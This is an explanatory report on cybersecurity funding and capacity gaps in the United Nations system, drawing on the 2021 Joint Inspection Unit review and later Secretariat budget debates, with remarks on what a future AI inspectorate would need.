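# Cybersecurity capacity and funding gaps in the United Nations system, and what an AI inspectorate would need

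## The UN system and the 2021 review of its cybersecurity

Cybersecurity in the United Nations (UN) system means protecting the computers, networks and data of some thirty international organizations. The system consists of the UN Secretariat, which serves the General Assembly and the Security Council; funds and programmes such as the children's fund, UNICEF; specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO); and related bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Much of what outsiders know about the state of this protection comes from one review. *Cybersecurity in the United Nations system organizations* (Flores Callejas, Afifi and Lozinskiy, 2021) examined the arrangements of 27 organizations on behalf of the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), the UN system's external oversight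 body.

### How the system is built

Nobody runs the UN system as a whole. Each of the larger organizations has its own head, budget and governing body, an assembly or board of member states that sets policy and approves spending. Largely the same governments sit on these bodies, but different ministries represent them, for example health ministries at WHO and telecommunications ministries at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The heads of the organizations coordinate through the Chief Executives Board (CEB), which is chaired by the UN Secretary-General and cannot compel its members to do anything.

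The organizations have two main sources of money. Assessed contributions are dues that member states must pay, and they fund an organization's regular budget. Voluntary contributions come from states and other donors, often for a named purpose. Most organizations pay for cybersecurity mainly from the regular budget, which is predictable but slow to adjust to new threats.

Over the years, each UN organization also bought or wrote its own computer systems with little regard for what the others were doing. Most write their own security rules too, but the UN Environment Programme and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, instead follow the Secretariat's security policy.

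Many of the organizations, however, share buildings, data centres or servers. An intruder who gains administrator rights in one organization can use such a link to move into another, a technique called pivoting. Flores Callejas and colleagues warned that this movement can look like normal traffic. Even a well-defended agency therefore has good reason to care about weak security in the organizations it is linked to.

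Some of the sharing is deliberate. The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which the UN, the UN Development Programme and WHO founded in 1971, hosts computer systems for other organizations and sells them optional services at cost. Security is one of its newer services. According to UNICC's *cybersecurity solutions* page, its security services have 90 partners, which must include many bodies outside the UN system.

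### What the Joint Inspection Unit can and cannot require

The Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) began as a General Assembly experiment. Its inspectors have served since 1968, and it became permanent under a statute that the Assembly adopted in 1976 and that took effect in 1978. According to the JIU, the Assembly appoints up to eleven inspectors, who serve in a personal capacity for five years and can be reappointed once. Organizations opt in to the unit's oversight. The JIU counts 28 participating organizations in 2026, and the International Organization for Migration will become the 29th in 2027.

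Under the unit's founding text, as reproduced in a United Nations document, inspectors may arrive without notice and should receive full cooperation, including any document they request. But they have "no power of decision". An inspector can recommend that an organization hire a security officer, for example, but the head of that organization and its governing body decide whether to do it.

The statute of the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU) ties the inspectors' powers to "the efficiency of the services and the proper use of funds", and the General Assembly chooses inspectors for their experience in administration and finance. A JIU review of cybersecurity is therefore a management review, and the three inspectors drew on outside experts for the technical parts. The unit also faces practical limits. Wolfgang Münch, a former inspector, recalled in a JIU interview that visas for inspectors' missions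 had in isolated cases taken a long time. He also argued that when money is short, capacity rather than priority determines what the unit reviews. The International Trade Centre, one of the JIU's 28 participating organizations, did not take part in the cybersecurity review, so the review's totals cover 27.

### What cybersecurity covers

The inspectors found no agreed definition of cybersecurity among the UN organizations, so they used one from the ITU, which is based on three objectives.

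- **Confidentiality** means that only people with permission can read the data. An intruder who copied the personal records of refugees from a UN server would break it.
- **Integrity** means that data stay as their authorized editors left them. The UN keeps legal texts and historical archives that governments treat as the true record, and a forger who quietly changed one could do harm without taking anything. The danger seemed serious enough to the JIU for a separate letter to the heads of organizations, by Flores Callejas and Lozinskiy (2021), in *Management letter on securing the integrity of documents, records and archives*.
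- **Availability** means that authorized people can reach data and systems when they need them. An attacker who locked the World Food Programme out of its own delivery records in the middle of a famine would break it.

Organizations do not give equal attention to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Some of the internal risk registers the inspectors saw (management's lists of the dangers it is tracking) focused almost entirely on availability. Flores Callejas and colleagues thought this might be because protecting confidentiality and integrity takes more complex measures. A simpler reason may also be that staff notice an outage at once but don't notice when an intruder has only copied a file.

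A chief information security officer is responsible for an organization's information security, which involves writing the rules, assessing risks with other departments, investigating major breaches and recommending improvements. In some UN organizations this officer heads a unit, while in others general computing staff do the job alongside their other duties.

A security operations centre monitors an organization's systems day to day and detects and handles intrusions. Its analysts collect records from servers, laptops and network equipment and compare them with threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and the traces they leave. For example, if an attacker has used a particular server against one agency, analysts at another can search their own records for contact with that server. An organization can run its own centre, hire a company to run one, or subscribe to the one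 that UNICC shares among its clients. UNICC also sells threat intelligence, which was its most popular security service in 2021, when 17 of the participating organizations subscribed to it.

### How the inspectors did the review

The inspectors included the review in their programme for 2020. They sent the organizations two questionnaires, read policies and audit reports, and held 45 interviews with officials in charge of computing and security and some senior managers. They also interviewed oversight bodies, the UN's department for physical security and UNICC. A group of security officers from city governments described how public bodies outside the UN deal with similar problems. All the interviews took place by video because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspectors thought some people might have shared less than they would have in person. The organizations could comment on a draft and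 correct factual errors. The information was current as of May 2021.

For the review, the inspectors asked each organization to rate itself, from weak to very strong, at identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting intrusions, responding to them and recovering. They did not scan networks or commission penetration tests, in which specialists are authorized to try to break in as a real intruder would. Most organizations called their response capacity average, and only a third called it strong or very strong. When the inspectors put the same question to UNICC about the organizations it knew, it gave ratings from average to weak. UNICC is not disinterested either, because it sells cybersecurity services, but the gap is a reason to read the self-ratings with some caution.

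The published report left out further detail. Organizations feared that an account of their weak points would help attackers, so most results appear only as totals. The inspectors named organizations mainly when describing good practices and in annexes that set out policies, reporting lines and memberships. They reported, for example, that about a third of the organizations neither managed nor protected mobile devices centrally, but did not name them.

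Answers collected in this way are fairly good evidence of formal arrangements, such as whether a policy exists, whom the security officer reports to and which services an organization buys, because the inspectors could ask for documents on these points. The checking was still partial. In the questionnaire, 24 of the 27 organizations said that their corporate risk register covered cybersecurity, but only 11 supplied extracts.

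The answers are much weaker evidence of how often intruders get in and what damage they do. Organizations mostly rated the harm from past incidents as minor or insignificant, and none called it severe, but their incident records were patchy and followed no common method. Eleven organizations confirmed at least one major attack that had affected their operations. The true number is higher, because other organizations did not tell the inspectors about such attacks even though they were on the public record. Flores Callejas and colleagues suggested that officials are slow to admit weakness where funding depends on reports of good performance.

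The bias may well run the other way on funding, since many interviewees would have benefited from a larger security budget. A questionnaire also cannot reveal intrusions that the victim never noticed, which are the kind that skilled state attackers aim for. The review therefore cannot support a ranking of the organizations or a claim that any one of them would withstand a particular attacker, and the inspectors offered neither.

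### Findings and recommendations

The review's main finding was that cybersecurity was uneven across organizations, and the inspectors concluded that the system is only as secure as its weakest member. Every organization had experienced some form of attack and saw the need to invest in defence, but four had barely begun to develop a cybersecurity function. Governing bodies tended to see the subject as a technical matter and gave little direction. Most organizations reported that their security funding had risen in recent years, but the vast majority still considered it too low. Employees who broke security rules seldom faced consequences. No single body was responsible for driving a common approach across the system. The security chiefs meet in the Information Security Special Interest Group, a forum under the CEB, but the group has no operational arm to carry out what it agrees. UNICC has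 staff and equipment for such work, but it serves only the organizations that choose to buy its services, which about two thirds did. Organizations were willing to share threat intelligence but much less willing to show one another their own weaknesses.

They made five formal recommendations:

1. The executive heads of the organizations should prepare a comprehensive report on their cybersecurity framework no later than 2022 and present it to their governing bodies at the earliest opportunity.
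2. The governing bodies should consider these reports and give strategic guidance on further improvements. This recommendation has no deadline.
3. The Director of UNICC should seek to establish, by the end of 2022, a trust fund through which donors could pay for shared security services.
4. The General Assembly should take note of the proposed fund and invite member states to contribute, no later than its seventy-seventh session, which opened in September 2022.
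5. The Secretary-General should report to the General Assembly on how to bring physical security and cybersecurity closer together, no later than its seventy-eighth session, which opened in September 2023.

In four of the five formal recommendations, the inspectors ask for a report, for discussion of a report, or for the Assembly to take note and invite donations. Only the third recommendation would create anything new. The inspectors also thought it worthwhile to define a minimum level of defence for every organization, but they put this among 35 informal suggestions, which carry less weight.

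The inspectors could not enforce any of this, so they relied on persuasion. According to the Joint Inspection Unit's *JIU and DMSPC co-host event on Cybersecurity*, they urged member states at a meeting on 4 November to set aside enough time for the organizations' reports, ask for more information where needed, and take requests for resources seriously.

This record is also relevant to proposals for an AI inspectorate, an international body that would check whether states and companies keep to an agreement on AI development. No such inspectorate exists, but if governments built one inside the UN system or on the same pattern, it would probably start with shared suppliers and a budget that member states control. It would also hold secrets that the most capable intelligence services would want to steal or alter.

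## What counts as a funding gap

A funding gap is the difference between what an organization spends on security and a benchmark. The benchmark can be what comparable organizations spend, what the organization needs to spend according to its own risk assessment, or what a likely attacker can spend. The same budget can look generous by one benchmark and far too small by another, so a claim that the UN underfunds cybersecurity means little without a stated benchmark.

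### Peers, risks and attackers

The easiest method is to take the share of the information and communications technology (ICT) budget that similar organizations spend on security and apply it to the organization's own ICT budget. The difficulty is choosing suitable peers. EDUCAUSE, an association for ICT staff in higher education, reported in *Charting Your Course* (2018) that universities and colleges spent roughly 3% of their ICT budgets on security. Only 34% of them had anyone whose main job was information security. A UN agency that used this group as its benchmark would be matching the spending of organizations that mostly had no dedicated security officer.

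An organization's own risk assessment produces a figure better suited to it. Staff list what the organization has to protect, how someone could harm it, and which controls would reduce the risk to a level the governing body accepts. The funding gap is the cost of the controls not yet in place.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which handles international patent applications, uses a strict version of this method called the Sherwood Applied Business Security Architecture. Every business requirement must have at least one security control that meets it, and every control must trace back to a requirement. For example, one requirement might be that nobody outside WIPO can read an application before publication. If no control enforces this, WIPO has a gap and can work out what closing it would cost. If WIPO pays for a control that serves no requirement, it is overspending. Flores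 Callejas and colleagues thought the method was worth exploring elsewhere, although they found it somewhat complex and said it needs a lot of customization.

The size of a funding gap still depends on how much risk the governing body will accept. Two agencies with identical systems can have different gaps if one governing body accepts more risk than the other, and a governing body short of money can close its gap on paper by accepting more. An agency also has little reason to count the harm an intruder could do to the organizations linked to it.

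The attacker's budget is the hardest of the three to measure, because intelligence services do not publish what they spend on a target, but a hypothetical case shows why it matters. An organization spends $1 billion a year, including $10 million on ICT, of which $800,000 goes to security. That is 8% of the ICT budget, slightly above the industry average of 7% that UN officials have cited, so the organization has no funding gap by peer comparison. Its own risk assessment, written with criminals and careless staff in mind, might put the need at $1 million, which leaves a gap of $200,000. If a foreign intelligence service assigns 20 specialists to obtain the organization's files, at a full cost of $250,000 each per year, it spends $5 million a year, more than six times the organization's entire security budget.

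A six-to-one budget ratio does not determine which side wins. The defenders know their own network and benefit from fixes that software makers develop for all their customers. But they have to protect every server and laptop, because attackers need only one way in. The attacker's budget is therefore more useful for checking whether a defence is plausible than as a spending target for the defender.

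It also matters only where such an attacker is likely. An agency that mainly publishes crop statistics may reasonably budget for defence against criminals alone, but an AI inspectorate would also have to budget for defence against intelligence services, which would be interested in its files from the start. It would also have few peers to compare itself with.

### The estimate of 1% of 1%

For the UN's funding gap, the inspectors quoted a peer comparison from a 2018 record of the UN's information security chiefs. The chiefs estimated that less than 1% of UN spending went on ICT and less than 1% of that on information security, against an industry average of about 7%.

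For an organization that spends $1 billion a year, this means an ICT budget of under $10 million and a security budget of under $100,000. The security budget is probably less than the full yearly cost of one experienced security officer in Geneva or New York.

The wording doesn't make clear what the 7% is a share of. If it is a share of ICT spending, which is how EDUCAUSE expresses its figure for universities, the organization should be spending $700,000. If it is a share of all spending, the organization should be spending $70 million, or seven times its entire ICT budget, which makes this reading hard to believe.

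| Yardstick | Security budget for a $1 billion organization | Shortfall if it spends $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of ICT spending (universities, 2018) | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| 7% of ICT spending | $700,000 | $600,000 |
| 7% of all spending | $70 million | $69.9 million |

The table uses the security chiefs' upper limits as the actual figures. An organization that spent less than $10 million on ICT could have a smaller dollar shortfall by the first two yardsticks. But if less than 1% of its ICT budget went to security, it would still need to spend more than seven times as much on security to reach 7%.

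The security chiefs' estimate that ICT accounts for less than 1% of spending looks too low, at least for the Secretariat. The UN Board of Auditors put the UN's ICT resources for 2018–2019 at $1,376.4 million, or about $688 million a year, excluding Umoja, the Secretariat's administrative software. For this to be less than 1% of spending, the Secretariat would have had to spend more than $68.8 billion a year. Its regular budget was $3.8 billion even in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). Peacekeeping and voluntary contributions add to that, but by far less than $65 billion. Perhaps the security chiefs defined ICT more narrowly, for example by counting only central computing departments. The inspectors quoted the estimate without explaining how it was calculated.

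An error of this kind changes the dollar amounts but does not change the sevenfold ratio. If the Secretariat spent 1% of its $688 million on security, it spent $6.9 million a year, while 7% would have been $48 million. The shortfall grows to about $41 million. This calculation combines the security chiefs' estimate with the auditors' total, and the 1% remains unconfirmed.

### Why the real total is unknown

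The inspectors asked every organization what it spent on ICT and on security, but concluded, as the security chiefs had in 2018, that figures for the system as a whole were hard to establish.

UN organizations generally have no separate budget line for cybersecurity. They pay for it from the lines for staff, equipment or running costs, sometimes within the ICT budget and sometimes outside it. For example, an engineer who spends half the week installing security updates would appear in the accounts simply as ICT staff.

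Funding sources add to the confusion. An organization may pay for security from its regular budget, voluntary contributions and a capital fund for large projects, and report on each differently. Several organizations also separate one-off investments from running costs, so the cost of a new monitoring system and the cost of the people who operate it can appear in different documents. In one organization, a large part of the ICT money was in the programme budgets of departments outside ICT.

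Security spending figures also depend on which costs an organization counts. Direct costs include salaries, software licences and services from outside providers. Indirect costs mostly arise after an incident, when an organization hires emergency help, repairs its systems, loses working time and retrains staff. An organization that counts both will appear to spend more on security after a bad year, though much of the increase comes from dealing with damage.

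Other organizations have the same problem. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, noted in 2016 that few accounting systems show security spending separately and that chief information security officers usually cannot see what their organization spends on it. The 7% also calls for caution, because an industry average has to draw on accounts with the same fault.

A total for cybersecurity spending is possible when a legislature requires one. A 2017 law requires the US President's budget to include an analysis of federal cybersecurity funding, and agencies supply data detailed enough to add up. But the total combines spending on protecting the agencies' own systems with spending on other work, such as research, technical standards and cybercrime investigations. The European Union has set a cybersecurity spending target for its own institutions.

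Flores Callejas and colleagues did not ask the UN's governing bodies for a comparable total. They thought calculating one would take far more effort than it was worth, because they doubted the number would show much about protection.

### Spending from 2015 to 2020

Even without totals, the inspectors could ask whether funding was rising or falling. Most organizations reported that it rose between 2015 and 2020, but staffing had not kept pace.

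A funding gap can also widen while the budget grows. One organization, which the inspectors did not name, said that the cost of protecting itself had tripled over four years. If its budget had covered the full cost at the start and then doubled, it would have covered only two thirds of the cost by the end. One organization's experience cannot be generalized to all 27.

Some of the new money for security may have been moved from other work. Where member states hold an organization's total budget flat, managers can raise security spending only by taking money from something else, usually other ICT work. For example, a manager might pay for better monitoring by keeping an old server for three more years, and that server might then become the easiest way for an attacker to get in. The inspectors doubted that organizations could keep shifting money this way for long. They were also concerned that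 resources had grown more slowly than attackers' skill and the organizations' reliance on ICT, but they had no figures for what attackers spend.

Security projects are also hard to fund because they tend to run for several years, longer than a budget cycle. A few organizations keep special funds that can help. WHO has one for ICT infrastructure, and WIPO and the IAEA have funds they can use for major projects.

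### Whether the amount spent shows the level of protection

The inspectors warned governing bodies against treating the size of a security budget as a measure of safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The protection that a sum of money buys depends on where the organization spends it.
2. UN organizations had no consistent way of deciding where to spend it, so they risked wasting part of what they had.
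3. Some protection comes from things that money does not buy, such as managers who follow the security rules themselves. An executive head who approves a bigger budget may even consider the job done and leave the spending to people further down who have no overall plan.
4. Attempts to express the right level of spending as a percentage of the ICT budget had produced no meaningful results.

They concluded that spending is a poor guide to the level of protection, and that governing bodies should care more about what the money is spent on than about the total.

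Gartner provides some outside support for this, reporting that secure organizations sometimes spend a smaller share of their ICT budget on security than average. This is possibly because a few simple, well-maintained systems cost less to defend than a large collection of old ones. An agency with a simple, well-maintained network could therefore spend less than the 7% and still be safer than an agency that spends more.

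The argument is a sound warning against ranking organizations by their budgets, but it does not show that an underfunded organization would gain little from more money. Below a certain budget, an organization cannot cover basic work, however it sets its priorities. A week has 168 hours, so watching a network around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even before sick leave and holidays. A budget of $100,000 cannot pay for that. The inspectors accepted this too, and wrote that organizations serious about protecting their data must fund the work properly.

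Practitioners in the organizations gave the funding shortage more weight. They said it most severely affected staff numbers and in-house expertise, investment in infrastructure, and the replacement of obsolete applications. The inspectors suggested that organizations with little money could make more use of open-source software, which usually has no licence fee. But installing, configuring and maintaining it takes skilled staff, which these organizations say they lack most.

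These officials would benefit from a bigger budget, so evidence from someone else is useful. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) is the expert body that examines the Secretariat's budget proposals before member states decide on them. *Доработанные элементы стратегии в области информационно-коммуникационных технологий* (2024), the Russian text of its report on the Secretariat's ICT strategy, describes penetration tests by outside specialists in 2023 and 2024. The most common weaknesses were insecure settings, information leaks, and outdated, vulnerable technology.

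The outdated technology supports the practitioners' view, since replacing it costs money. The insecure settings better support the inspectors' view, because staff can often correct a setting without buying anything. But someone still needs time to find the insecure setting, and an ICT officer who handles security alongside other duties may not have that time. I would not assign each weakness a single cause, but both explanations seem to apply in the Secretariat.

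### What the Secretariat asked for after 2021

The inspectors advised organizations to base funding requests on a thorough risk assessment and a business case that sets out costs, benefits, risks, expected savings and the possible cost of doing nothing. They had found that governing bodies were more willing to pay when managers made a convincing case, as at WIPO, the International Labour Organization, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR.

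In the United Nations' *Information and communications technology strategy* (2022), the Secretary-General set out a direction for 2023–2028 and made protecting the Secretariat's information one of three main goals. He proposed a cybersecurity programme across the whole Secretariat and acknowledged that some of the Secretariat's infrastructure had aged "beyond obsolescence". He wrote that the strategy would need resources, which the Secretariat would request later through the normal budget process.

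In December 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a refined ICT strategy that would streamline existing ICT spending, avoid duplication and include an estimate of the resources required. He responded in September 2024 with *Refined elements of the information and communications technology strategy* (2024).

ACABQ considered that some of the Assembly's requests had gone unanswered. It noted that the Secretariat still lacked baseline information for parts of the strategy, and recommended that the Assembly ask for basic figures, including total ICT costs by department and type of expense. It also wanted to know how many staff, contractors and consultants worked on ICT, what equipment the Secretariat owned, and when it planned to replace that equipment. Such information was evidently hard to gather, as only 39 of the Secretariat's 94 entities replied when it surveyed them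 about their ICT.

The Assembly responded in the spring of 2025 with a resolution that its budget committee, the Fifth Committee, had recommended on 28 March in *Programme budget for 2025* (2025). Member states asked the Secretary-General to list every proposed ICT project in order of urgency, with its expected cost and timetable, but they wanted the estimate "for information only". They added that endorsing the resolution did not prejudge future costs, which would have to go through the regular budget process.

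They also asked for a proposal on how to present all ICT budgets and spending together, and changed the strategy's lifetime by two years. They noted with concern that the Secretariat had carried out few of the Board of Auditors' recommendations. They called for a high level of protection when the Secretariat used emerging technologies, but in the section on the ICT strategy they approved no money for this or anything else.

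The cost estimates were still incomplete a year later. ACABQ returned to the subject in *Status of implementation of the information and communications technology strategy* (2026), dated 4 February. Later that month the Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries also speaking for China, said that the Secretariat had only partly answered the request for resource estimates. The group welcomed the review of more ICT budget proposals but again asked for consolidated reporting on ICT spending. On 15 April the Assembly adopted a further resolution, *Information and communications technology strategy* (2026), without a vote.

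So the missing total, which the inspectors had considered hardly worth the effort of finding, became an obstacle to funding. The Secretariat could not fully account for what it spent, and member states would not commit to spending more without a full account. Their caution is understandable, because heads of department in the Secretariat manage their own ICT resources, and an extra million dollars might easily pay for a system that another department already has. But outdated equipment remains vulnerable to attack while the Secretariat improves its accounting. The trust fund that the inspectors proposed for UNICC could avoid part of this problem by using voluntary contributions, though only for shared services.

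### The cash shortage and the cuts of 2026

An approved budget also does not guarantee that the cash will be available to spend. The Secretariat began 2024 with $859 million in unpaid dues and a cash deficit of $405 million. Managers had to hold back spending all year, and the organization borrowed from its reserves and from the accounts of closed tribunals. It still almost ran out of cash in December. In 2025 it restricted spending and hiring, aiming to save around $600 million, or about 17%, to avoid defaulting on its payments.

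One of the UN's financial rules makes the shortage worse. The Secretariat must return unspent money to member states as credits against their future dues, even if the money went unspent because members had paid late or not at all. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, told the Fifth Committee in October 2025 that the UN might have to return $600 million in 2027, potentially a fifth of the budget. He called this "a race to bankruptcy", according to the UN's account of the meeting, and asked the Assembly to suspend the credits due in 2026.

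The UN also cut the budget itself. In May 2025 Guterres proposed a regular budget of $3.715 billion for 2026, 2.6% less than in 2025. He then lowered the proposal to $3.238 billion under UN80, a reform programme he had launched in March. This was $577 million (about 15%) less than the 2025 budget, with 2,681 (about 19%) fewer posts. At the end of December the General Assembly adopted a budget of about $3.45 billion.

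These cuts do not apply to agencies with separate budgets, such as WHO and the IAEA.

It is hard to establish how the cuts affect security, because no budget line shows reductions or increases in security spending. The cuts targeted the larger Secretariat departments and administrative services. Guterres also proposed creating common administrative platforms, moving payroll to a single global team and relocating some work to cheaper locations. Fewer separate systems could be easier to defend, and replacing several old systems with a modern one might remove weaknesses that the penetration testers had found. But a shared platform would be a more valuable target, and a hiring freeze can leave a security post empty even when the budget still includes it.

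The usual peer comparison could even improve while this happens. Suppose a department spends $10 million on ICT, including $500,000, or 5%, on security. If it cuts its total ICT budget by 15% and leaves the security budget alone, security's share rises to 5.9%, which is closer to the industry average. If the $1.5 million it saved was meant for replacing old equipment, the department may well be easier to break into than before.

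## Staff, authority and tools

In cybersecurity, capacity is an organization's ability to prevent intrusions, detect the ones that get through, respond to them and recover. Suppose an intruder tricks an agency employee into revealing a password. The agency can prevent the intrusion by also requiring a code from the employee's phone. If it doesn't, an analyst may still detect a login at 3 a.m. from a country where the agency has no staff. Someone on duty must then respond by locking the account and disconnecting the laptop, or detecting the login achieves little. To recover, ICT staff restore the files the intruder deleted and check the others for changes.

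An agency that spends $200,000 on monitoring software still lacks capacity if nobody has time to read the alerts.

Certification is not the same as capacity either. The best-known certificate is for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, including access rights, incidents and compliance with the organization's own rules. An organization has to pass an independent audit every year to keep the certificate. Most organizations in the JIU review held the certificate, planned to get it or followed the standard without it.

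A certificate is good evidence that an organization has security rules and reviews them regularly. It is weaker evidence of capacity, partly because the organization itself states which of the standard's controls are relevant to it. An agency with a well-written procedure for attacks could still fail because the officer it says to call is on leave. Some UN officials also told the inspectors that certification relies heavily on formal compliance, which can reward favourable over realistic reporting. Flores Callejas and colleagues considered both certification and informal use of a standard helpful, especially at different stages of building a defence.

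A penetration test measures capacity more directly, particularly if it also shows whether the defenders notice the testers. One UN organization let the outside testers and its own security analysts discuss the results and possible fixes during the simulated attack.

### Who does the work

At least 16 organizations had dedicated security staff, ranging from a single officer, sometimes part-time, to a larger unit under a chief information security officer. In ten others, ICT officers handled security alongside their other duties. The inspectors considered the security function "nascent at most" in four organizations, which they did not name.

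The figure of 16 is slightly high because it includes the UN Population Fund, which was still recruiting its security chief in January 2021 and relied on its ICT department in the meantime. The 16 and the ten add up to 26 rather than 27 because the inspectors' list of staffing arrangements leaves out UN-Habitat, the UN's programme for cities.

The ten organizations without dedicated staff included some small agencies, such as the Universal Postal Union, but not all ten were small. The UN Environment Programme, also among them, had revenue of $975 million in 2023, according to the UN Board of Auditors' *Concise summary of the principal findings, conclusions and recommendations* (2024).

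A part-time arrangement leaves little time for monitoring. If an ICT officer could spare one eight-hour day a week for security, and the agency's software raised 40 alerts a day, the officer would have less than two minutes for each of the week's 280 alerts, even without installing updates or training colleagues. Most alerts would be false alarms, but the officer would have to look at them to find out which.

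UNICC offers a service that performs the functions of a security chief for organizations without one, and the inspectors recommended it as an alternative for those that could not create a post immediately. Six organizations subscribed in January 2021, but three of them (UNICEF, the Food and Agriculture Organization and UNESCO) already had dedicated staff. Of the ten organizations without dedicated staff, which seemed to need the service most, two subscribed, one had done so in the past and seven never had. The inspectors did not explain why so few subscribed. Cost may be one reason, and organizations without security expertise may not recognize that they need the service.

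Many organizations also used consultants and contractors, which is often sensible because few agencies need a full-time specialist in, say, recovering deleted data. But successive temporary contracts do not build lasting knowledge of an organization's systems, and UN organizations have less power to discipline contractors than staff. Interviewees said experienced security specialists were scarce worldwide. Most organizations trained at least some of their ICT staff in security, but usually without long-term goals.

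The inspectors suspected that these differences in staffing mostly reflected what organizations could afford rather than what they had chosen. They recommended dedicated in-house expertise for each organization, partly because an intruder who gets into a poorly protected organization can move from there into others.

### Equipment and old systems

Most organizations had firewalls or other systems to block intruders, and two thirds had tools for monitoring their networks. Thirteen, just under half, had a security event management system, which is software that collects records from many machines in one place and looks for patterns. For example, one failed login means nothing to a laptop's user, but an analyst who sees one on each of 500 laptops may recognize someone trying a common password.

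Laptops and phones were a weaker point. About a third of the organizations did not manage mobile devices centrally, and seven said their field offices managed devices separately from headquarters. Without central management, an ICT department may not know whether a phone has the latest security update, or be able to erase it if it is stolen. Only two organizations mentioned encrypting laptops and other devices, which makes the data on a stolen device unreadable. Others may have done so without mentioning it. These weaknesses would also matter for an AI inspectorate, because its inspectors would probably carry laptops with confidential notes into countries whose governments would like to read them.

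When staff began working from home during the pandemic, most organizations started to require a second proof of identity for remote access, such as a code sent to a phone.

Several organizations described old software as a major source of vulnerability. Their staff had often written it for a private office network, assuming everyone on it could be trusted. Remote access and cloud computing then exposed it to attackers it was never designed to resist. Standard scanning tools may not recognize software that exists in only one organization, and even when they find a flaw, there may be no fix. An intruder can also use the old program to reach newer ones on the same servers. Replacing it can be expensive, and the department that paid for it may want to keep it.

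Software that the manufacturer still supports also needs constant attention. More than half of the organizations had some system for finding and fixing flaws, but several checked only once a year or less. If an agency scans its servers every January and researchers publish a flaw in February, attackers may have eleven months to use it. The World Food Programme, UNESCO, ICAO and UNRWA (the UN agency for Palestine refugees) reported checking continuously.

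ICT departments did not know about some of the software on UN networks. Staff had opened free accounts for storing files or building websites because the official tools were slow, expensive or unsuitable. The inspectors did not want organizations simply to forbid this, since it often showed a healthy willingness to innovate. They suggested giving staff a secure place to experiment and better information about approved tools.

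It is hard to say how much capacity this adds up to. UNICC's ratings, from average to weak, were lower than the organizations' own. UNICC has a commercial interest and could judge only its own clients. But it sees some of their security problems directly and can compare them, so its ratings deserve somewhat more weight than the self-ratings. The disagreement is fairly small, because the organizations did not seem very confident in their own capacity either.

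### Whom the security chief reports to

In 23 of the 26 organizations on the inspectors' list, the person or team in charge of cybersecurity reported to the head of ICT. The IAEA, probably the closest existing model for an AI inspectorate, was one of the 23. There were three exceptions:

- At the UN Office for Project Services, the security chief reported to the chief finance officer, who was also director of administration.
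- At ICAO, the security chief reported to the head of administration.
- At WIPO, one chief was responsible for both physical and information security and reported to an assistant director general.

Cybersecurity is usually part of the ICT department, partly because it began there as a technical job. International standards do not specify where in an organization it belongs.

The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, however. A head of ICT has to deliver working systems quickly and cheaply, while a security chief has to consider what could go wrong with them. A security chief who wants to postpone a new system has to ask the head of ICT, who is responsible for delivering it on time and can also decide whether anyone more senior hears about the disagreement. Rank makes this harder for the security chief, who in UN organizations usually held a P-4 or P-5 post, the two grades just below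 director.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the arrangement anyway. Security staff need detailed technical knowledge of the systems they protect, and the ICT department usually has to act during an attack. Separating the two could slow the response. Security chiefs can also be too cautious, and an organization that postpones every project until it is perfectly safe will not do its job. Flores Callejas and colleagues pointed out that balancing competing goals is an ordinary part of management and that the executive head is best placed to do it.

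The inspectors therefore asked that the security chief be able to address senior management independently and contribute to work such as risk management and physical security, without asking organizations to move the post out of ICT. They thought this worked best with a strong committee of all the relevant departments, and cited WIPO and ICAO as good examples. They also stressed the authority to compel action across the organization, but their advice on placement aimed to ensure that the chief is heard and did not include a power to stop an unsafe system.

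### Two organizations with the same budget

A hypothetical case shows what this power could add. Two organizations each spend $1 million a year on security and have the same software and number of staff. Each plans to open a website on Monday where conference delegates upload scans of their passports. On Friday, each security chief discovers a flaw that would let a stranger download the scans. Fixing it will take a week. Delaying the launch would cost $20,000 in extra work, and a breach during that week would cost about $1 million.

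Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a breach during the week is above 2%, since 2% of $1 million is $20,000. If the real chance is 5%, opening on time has an expected cost of $50,000.

In the first organization, the security chief has the authority to halt the launch and uses it. In the second, the decision belongs to the head of ICT, who will take all the blame for a delay but expects to share the blame for a breach with several others. If the head of ICT therefore treats a $1 million breach as if it cost $200,000, a delay seems worthwhile only when the chance of a breach is above 10%. The head of ICT lets the website open on Monday. Both organizations have the same budget and detected the same flaw, but only the first could act on it in time.

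The first organization has the opposite problem when the risk is small. A security chief who is blamed for breaches but not delays might treat the $20,000 delay as costing only $4,000, and halt the launch whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.4%. If the real chance is 1%, the organization spends $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. The mistake could be much worse if the system directed food deliveries during a famine.

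Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, which makes it easier for each official to believe the estimate that suits them. One compromise would be to let the security chief halt a system for a day or two while the executive head decides whether to extend the halt. Essential systems could be exempt. The inspectors' proposal would also help the second organization by letting its security chief take the problem directly to senior management, but only if someone senior answers before Monday.

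### Who watches the network

The JIU inspectors found that some organizations used in-house security operations centres, while others used hired or shared ones. Some instead spread the work among staff in different places or combined internal and external teams.

An in-house centre can react faster because its analysts know the organization and can directly control its laptops and servers. It is also the most expensive option, since monitoring around the clock takes several people for each position. Serious attacks are infrequent and call for different skills each time, so an agency may struggle to keep the right specialists available. The inspectors thought only a few UN organizations could afford to rely entirely on their own staff.

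An outside company can spread the cost of specialists over many customers and add people during an attack. But the organization that hires it exposes sensitive data to outsiders it may not have vetted. A standard service may not suit the organization's systems, or changing supplier may be difficult. The inspectors also warned of limited transparency about incidents.

UNICC's shared centre has many of the advantages and drawbacks of an outside supplier, but it specializes in UN organizations, so what it learns from an attack on one client may help it protect another. UNICC (2025) reported that the centre operated day and night and monitored more than 80,000 devices in 2024. Its analysts assess how serious incidents are, and an emergency team works to contain them. The number of devices indicates the scale of the service but not how many intrusions it caught or missed.

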